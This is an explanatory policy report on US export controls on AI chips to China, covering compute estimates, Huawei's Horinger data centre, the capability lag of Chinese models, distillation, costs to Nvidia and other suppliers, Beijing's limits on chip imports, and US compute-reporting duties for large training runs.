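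- Manufacturers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and not to withstand tampering.

Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites another study that found no working prototypes. By one estimate in the taxonomy, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering, and it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If the companies started in 2027, meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2035, and the millions of AI chips sold before then would still run without them.

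## Have the controls limited what Chinese AI developers can build?

Usage meters are still years away, so the US relies on keeping chips from Chinese developers. They have far less computing power than their American competitors, and their best models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year. It is harder to show that the shortage of computing power causes the lag, or that export controls cause much of the shortage or the lag.

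### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and found that this share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the US. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented chips, is 14% of the world's 20 million H100e at the time.

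ChinaTalk's breakdown largely explains the differences:

| Chips counted | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row covers roughly what Epoch AI counted as Chinese-owned. The third covers everything physically in China and comes close to Epoch AI's 10%. That 10% probably includes some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs may record them like any other import. ChinaTalk took much of its sales data from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk's range is also wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, which is a share of 9% to 24%.

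The one figure from the Chinese side comes from a government speech that a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to. It put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit calculations, or 0.8 million if he meant 8-bit ones.

Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, so China depends heavily on two channels that the US is trying to close. Even with both, China had little more than half the compute of Google, which owned about 5 million H100e. Dozens of Chinese companies also have to share that compute.

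### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of how much compute one Chinese developer can gather in one place for a large training run, which national totals do not show. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site held 81,000 H100e in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had already reached 80,000 H100e in August 2024, when it was the largest in the world. Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity had since doubled every seven months.

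Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and used the heat it could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw. It checked this estimate against the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). It estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The substation and generator checks support the power estimate better than the chip estimate.

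Xataka concludes that chips, not electricity, limit Chinese data centres. This is plausible, but Horinger is not independent proof of it, because Epoch AI used the supply of Huawei chips as an input. Xataka also reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would get 40% of the computing power from the same power supply.

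Horinger is small by American standards but in theory large enough to train a leading model. If its chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak for 90 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That matches Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, a large American model from 2025, and is over 30 times Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Huawei would struggle to reach that rate. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. At the time, all of Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on their specifications.

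Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the American record keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will fall further behind in relative terms.

### How far behind the models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, has come from the US. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025.

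Epoch AI has also published a newer figure of four months, but it measures the gap between open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can only use through the developer's service. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones.

The scores behind that figure allow a rough update for China. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, had passed that level five months earlier with 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so the true lag could be several months longer or shorter.

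Two government bodies have run their own tests. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the July 2026 results of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *Import AI 465*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

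| Chinese model | Tested by | Skills tested | Closest US models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |

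UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It found a somewhat longer lag on simulated attacks that take many steps.

DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was only two months behind. CAISI found the larger gap mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which use private questions. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Public tests can make models look alike because the questions may have leaked into the training data and top scores are close to the maximum.

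CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what users can do.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the percentage to Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there, and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

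The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a lead of 39 means that voters preferred the American model about 56% of the time. That is good evidence that Chinese chatbots please people almost as much as American ones do, but not that they can do equally difficult work. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also rate the two sides' models as equal, but they judge the US and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

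The most recent joint test supports the view that a gap remains on difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's newest model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The assessment did not estimate the gap in months.

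### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek trained its R1 model and R1's predecessor, V3, on Nvidia chips. Because R1 briefly came close to the best American models in early 2025, DeepSeek is the example most often used to argue that the controls failed. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, which together could have done that training in about a day.

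V3 is therefore strong evidence against the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, but weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. The disclosed figure may also be too low. ChinaTalk increases it by 50%, arguing that Chinese developers want to look efficient and avoid drawing attention to their chips.

Less is known about V4. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that many reports say DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical reports. Among the leading developers it examined, only Z.ai had disclosed training on Ascend. CAISI tested V4 on Nvidia chips, but that doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

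If DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese hardware is already good enough to train a model about eight months behind the frontier. If it used Nvidia chips, V4 shows only that China still had enough of them, whether bought earlier, smuggled or rented.

Other companies' choices suggest that good training chips are scarce. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. In January 2026, several Chinese AI industry leaders publicly played down hopes of overtaking the US, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Such statements can be self-serving, since companies can cite a chip shortage to excuse late models and ask Beijing for money.

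There are also signs of growing confidence in Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of this claim, and of leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware, as something that needs checking.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to order Huawei chips for a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, the site would hold roughly 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. An order of that size would show that DeepSeek trusts the chips, but Huawei may need years to fill it.

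### Does less compute mean weaker models?

A developer with fewer chips can make up some of the difference by using them better. Epoch AI's data contain striking examples:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
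| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored far higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the training compute. It also matched Grok 4 six months later with little more than 1% of the compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, so training compute is a poor guide to quality even among American companies' models.

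Compute still matters, since American developers can use the same methods on more chips. The table also leaves out the many smaller runs developers use to test ideas before the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists experiments among the things that become harder with less compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

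ChinaTalk guesses that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. That is enough for about 107 runs the size of V3, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's efficiency, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 alone. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Chinese companies have little computing power to spare for failed experiments.

The second way to compensate is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026) lists it among the main Chinese responses to the compute shortage, along with espionage, smuggling, rental and domestic chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation and loopholes in the export rules have kept Chinese laboratories close. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and so has an interest in the argument, but it can also see who is querying its models.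 The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, tried to measure the effect, according to a second-hand account by Heffernan. It estimated that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, which would imply a lead of 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch AI and CAISI measure. But the match does not confirm that distillation explains the smaller lead, because efficient engineering or undercounted Chinese chips could also explain it.

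Results on cyber tasks give the distillation theory mixed support. Kimi K3 does poorly on cyberattacks, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests may be evidence of distillation. American companies block many cyber requests, so a developer copying their models would get fewer useful answers there. But GLM-5.2 has a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall.

Chips bought before a rule took effect also delay its consequences. Blablová and Rahman report that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data were trained on Western hardware. An H800 bought in 2023 still works in 2026, although it falls further behind the newest chips each year. If the controls work mainly by denying China newer chips, their effect should have become visible only in 2025 and 2026.

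American companies would probably lead even without controls, because they invest much more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The controls may cause part of that difference, since Chinese companies cannot spend money on banned Nvidia chips.

France's Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on the ECI, while DeepSeek's updated R1 of the same month scored 142. This shows that a country can lag behind the US even with unrestricted access to chips. It doesn't show how China would have done without controls, because Mistral is only one company and had a different budget.

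There is also no good baseline from before the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first major rule, so nobody can use it to check whether China's lag grew when the rule took effect.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Supporters' best evidence for the controls is the amount of compute China has. Its share of legally owned compute has fallen, even though Chinese companies want more chips badly enough to pay smugglers up to double and to rent whole data centres abroad. They would almost certainly have bought far more from Nvidia if they could. Supporters argue that the lag of four to eight months would be longer if the US enforced its rules, because there has been heavy leakage. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. McGuire argues against relaxing the rules, calculating that three million H200s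 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk estimates that they would about double what China has now.

A shortage of compute could also hurt Chinese companies in ways that tests of their best models don't measure. Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips to serve customers could be one reason, but so could low prices or businesses being slower to pay for AI.

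The critics' best evidence is the timing. The strict rules of October 2023 and the memory controls of December 2024 should have hurt most in 2025 and 2026, but the lag measured by UK AISI shrank in that period. Four to seven months is also a short delay if the aim is to deny military capability, especially for cyberattacks, since anyone who downloads an open model gets the same ability. UK AISI, quoted in The Decoder, warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

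USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, adds that the controls target the training of leading models but not their use in factories. China can gather industrial data from factories with open models that need few advanced chips, then use that data to build better models.

The controls have very probably left Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have had, as supporters argue. But critics are right that this has not produced a large or growing gap in capability, at least in public models. The evidence is consistent with the controls having lengthened China's lag by several months or having had almost no effect on it.

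The November 2026 limit on rentals will provide a test, though perhaps not a decisive one. If the Institute for Progress is right that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling counts equally, then a doubling adds about three and a quarter months. On that basis, losing all its rented compute, which ChinaTalk estimates at 36% of its total, would increase China's lag by only about two months, or one if distillation made up half the loss. CAISI's and UK AISI's estimates of the lag already differ by more than that for models released within a few months of each other, so a single new result will not settle the matter. A lag that kept growing through 2027 and 2028 would favour the supporters.

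Large sales of the H200 to China would test the reverse case. On the same assumptions, three million chips would shorten the lag by up to three and a half months. If Chinese models improved no faster after such sales, a lack of compute probably wasn't holding them back.

If American companies manage to block distillation and Chinese models then fall behind with no change in their developers' chip supply, distillation had hidden part of the controls' effect. The most damaging finding for the controls would be a Chinese model that matched the best American models on private tests and that its developer could show was trained entirely on Chinese chips, without distillation.

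## What have the controls cost, and how has China answered?

The controls have also taken customers away from American companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures this loss most carefully, though it mostly covers restrictions older than the AI chip rules. It examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists.

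### What listings cost American suppliers

The economists first examined share prices in 250 cases from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers. They used general market movements to predict how each supplier's shares would have moved without the listing. In the 20 days after an announcement, the shares did 2.5% worse than predicted. The shortfall in market value averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion.

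They also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of other American exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size. After a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% and their employment fell 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

The suppliers lost more business than the law required. They became at least 50% more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared these customers would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, they did not make up the loss with new customers in the US or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily, by replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones and buying more from companies in third countries. Nvidia's distributors reacted with similar caution to the November 2026 limit on rentals. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S.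 shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that some refuse to supply any company that rents computing power to Chinese businesses, although the rule allows small amounts.

The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not lost sales. The revenue figure may be somewhat too high, because the main analysis left out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included. Their sample contains few effects of the October 2022 rules, so it cannot show what the limits on AI chips cost.

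Critics of the controls worry most about research, which chip companies fund from sales. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models how American chipmakers would cut research if they lost the whole Chinese market. That scenario goes well beyond the present rules, and the results depend on the model's assumptions.

### Nvidia's losses and its waiting list

Nvidia has lost more Chinese business to the AI chip limits than any other company. On 9 April 2025 the US government told it that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). Its revenue still rose by 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported a net profit of $18.8 billion for the quarter, and an assessment that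 Nvidia had too many better opportunities for reworking the unsold chips to be worthwhile.

Most of the suppliers in the New York study could not replace their lost customers, but Nvidia had other customers waiting. When a company already sells every chip its foundry can make, losing a Chinese order costs it little, because it can use the capacity to fill another order. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, made this argument about the rental rule in November 2026, saying the backlog of orders meant the rule would not reduce total revenue. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia's growth after the H20 restriction supports her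 argument. It will no longer hold if the shortage ends.

The loss of the Chinese market may therefore matter more in the long run. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the new licence requirement stopped sales. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and its forecast for the next quarter included none. But Nvidia can legally export the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

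### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has answered with its own export controls on minerals whose production it dominates. Since August 2023, it has required licences to export gallium, used in radio and power chips, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the US. In April 2025, it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, motors and missiles.

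There is fairly good evidence that China's rare-earth controls changed American chip policy in 2025. When the US allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the negotiations over rare-earth magnets. The link was clearer that autumn. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

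The H200 decision of December 2025 also followed those talks, but it is a less certain case. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the decision for months. Trump also gave domestic economic reasons for it.

China has kept much of its leverage. In the October 2025 deal, the US agreed to lower tariffs in return for easier access to rare earths and Chinese purchases of farm goods. The two governments have extended the deal to 10 January 2027. Yet Chinese rare-earth exports to the US remain about 75% below their level before the controls, according to CSIS figures in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

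Despite that leverage, the US issued the rental rule in November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions with similar restrictions of its own.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

While the US relaxed some of its limits, China imposed limits on its own buyers. After the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

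The H200 shows how much an importing country can do to limit chip imports. The US approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). But in July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

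In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips, under import licences it granted case by case. Each company's American export licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

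CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, gives the fullest account of where the chips ended up:

| Stage | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the US by May 2026 | Nearly 900,000, including AMD's | Official licensing data |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people |
| Total that Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | A July report in The Information |
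| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | One unnamed person |

If each of the ten companies with American approval had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been 100,000, about a ninth of what the US had approved. Those chips would have provided 100,000 H100e of computing power, less than half that of the H20s China had bought legally.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler's statement implies that nearly all of them arrived after mid-July. If Nvidia had sold them for $2.4 billion, it would have received only $4,000 per chip. In late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market, or $37,500 per chip. Even at half that price, 600,000 chips would have brought in over $11 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than the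 two people said.

On 17 November 2026 Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown researcher, said China had already refused most deliveries by then. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, and he faces several congressional hearings on export controls and related matters (Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*).

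As of early December, therefore, Washington had licensed the chips, but no supplier was willing to ship them and Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Beijing's control was effective mainly because it applied to a few large companies that depend on the government's goodwill. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had still entered China through intermediaries, and by the end of October a server cost over $900,000, three times as much as a year earlier.

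### Why refuse chips that companies want?

Beijing may have set its limits to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, to gain a bargaining advantage, or to keep out chips it does not trust. Officials may have had all three aims, but each would lead to somewhat different policies.

Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to train their most valuable models on American chips. Officials would have little reason to allow this if they mainly feared hidden functions in the chips. Security fears better explain the ban in state-funded data centres, since government data might pass through those.

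Bargaining could explain why Beijing loosened its limits in August 2026, a month before Xi visited Washington. But refusing H200s would give Beijing leverage only if the US cared a great deal about selling them, and Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere. And in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked for easier access to a different product, the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs.

That request fits the aim of protecting Chinese chipmakers, and so does Beijing's reported preference that companies use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese processors for inference. This split gives Huawei customers for the work its chips can already do. Chinese companies ordered 3 million graphics cards, which would weaken this explanation if Beijing let them all in.

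Protecting Chinese chipmakers is therefore the best explanation for the limits on companies, though it overlaps with a reasonable fear of being cut off. In 2025, the US stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within about three months. A Chinese company that built its business on American chips would have to expect similar interruptions.

### Does selling older chips keep China dependent?

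Supporters of H200 sales argue that China will get chips somewhere, so the US should want them to come from Nvidia. Chinese developers who write their programs for Nvidia's software find it hard to switch to Huawei's, so Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve its products. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that shutting American companies out helps their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

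Opponents of the H200 sales argue that because Huawei is short of chips, each H200 simply adds to China's computing power. They also fear military use. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing, and that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026. It also reports that Nvidia asked some of the Chinese buyers for comments on the conditions that the US planned to impose.

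Beijing's refusal suggests that supporters are right about how dependence works. If cheap and plentiful Nvidia chips posed no threat to Huawei, Chinese officials would have less reason to keep them out. But the refusal also shows that the US cannot create dependence by offering to sell, because Beijing can see the same danger and decide how many chips to admit. The threat of a cut-off would give the US leverage over a dependent China, but it also makes Beijing unwilling to become dependent.

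The refusal is harder to reconcile with the claim that China badly needs the extra computing power. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, its government left hundreds of thousands of chips idle. But Chinese companies wanted the chips enough that some paid triple for a server. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress at its AI companies to help its chipmakers, perhaps because the AI companies could still rent chips abroad.

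A quota for training chips is also a poor outcome for the US by the reasoning of both supporters and opponents of chip sales to China. It gives Chinese developers the computing power they would find hardest to replace, while Huawei keeps the inference market where supporters hoped Nvidia would compete. So far the quantities have been too small for this to matter much.

The rental rule has made Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips more damaging to Chinese AI companies. According to reports collected by Korea JoongAng Daily, Z.ai may have to delay its next model, GLM-5.5, by several months because of the new restrictions, and Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia. The chips said to be in Hong Kong would supply 600,000 H100e, about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If Beijing admits them once its companies can no longer rent abroad, its earlier refusal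 depended on having another source of computing power. If it still keeps them out, it is willing to give up a large amount of computing power to avoid relying on Nvidia.

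## Have duties to report large training runs worked?

Governments have also tried to learn about large training runs without restricting them. The United States and the European Union both required developers to report runs above a compute threshold. The American duty lasted just under a year, and the European one has been enforceable only since August 2026.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. These companies had to report their training plans, their protection against theft and sabotage, who held the finished model's weights (its internal numbers), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour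 out of a model. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set provisional thresholds for the Commerce Department to use until it defined its own:

- more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model;
- more than 10²³ operations if the developer used mainly biological sequence data;
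- for a cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second within one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because specialised models need much less compute, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

The cluster threshold was high. At the H100's 8-bit speed it works out as:

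10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

Such a cluster, running at 40% of its peak, could pass the 10²⁶ threshold in 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could pass it in 73 days, but its owner would not have had to report the hardware. For clusters of that size, officials depended on the developer to report the run.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies about industries that matter for defence. The administration therefore needed no new law and could act within 90 days. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS argued that the government had to know whether these models were available, reliable and safe from tampering, because makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software would build them into their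 products. Republicans and the industry saw this use of the Act as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

The Act gives officials more power than they are known to have used. They can inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. The penalty for wilful refusal is small, at most $10,000 and a year in prison, though prison might worry an executive more than the fine.

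### What the government learned

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers now had to share their test results. Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) stated that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

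That claim is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote in September. BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than all or virtually all models then in use. If almost no finished model qualified, most of the red-team results must have concerned models that were below the threshold or still in development. Either is possible, because the order also covered companies that only planned to build a large model, and BIS may have asked for more than the order required. BIS described the survey as mandatory in the Federal Register and as a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

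The public cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish companies' answers unless the President decides that withholding them harms national defence. BIS sent the survey and at least some companies replied, but outsiders do not know how many companies received it, whether any refused or left things out, or whether BIS checked any of the figures. The officials who declared the survey a success were reporting on their own programme, a week before a presidential election.

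Still, the government probably learned something new from the survey. Companies often publish safety test results when they release a model, but they rarely announce which large runs they are planning or how they guard the weights. No public evidence shows that officials changed any decision because of what they learned.

### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

The survey collected information only once, but the order called for ongoing reports. In September 2024 BIS therefore proposed that companies above the thresholds report every quarter on anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had filed a report and had nothing further to add would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

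BIS also revised the definition of a cluster. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid the reporting duty by spreading a cluster over several connected buildings. BIS specified that training includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and that a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations.

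Under a quarterly schedule, a company could plan and finish a training run before it had to report it. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 73-day run the next day would finish at the end of June, more than two weeks before its next notification was due. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, asked for reports to be due only once or twice a year, and for 60 days to answer questions. With annual reports, BIS would have learned about many training runs only after the models were on sale.

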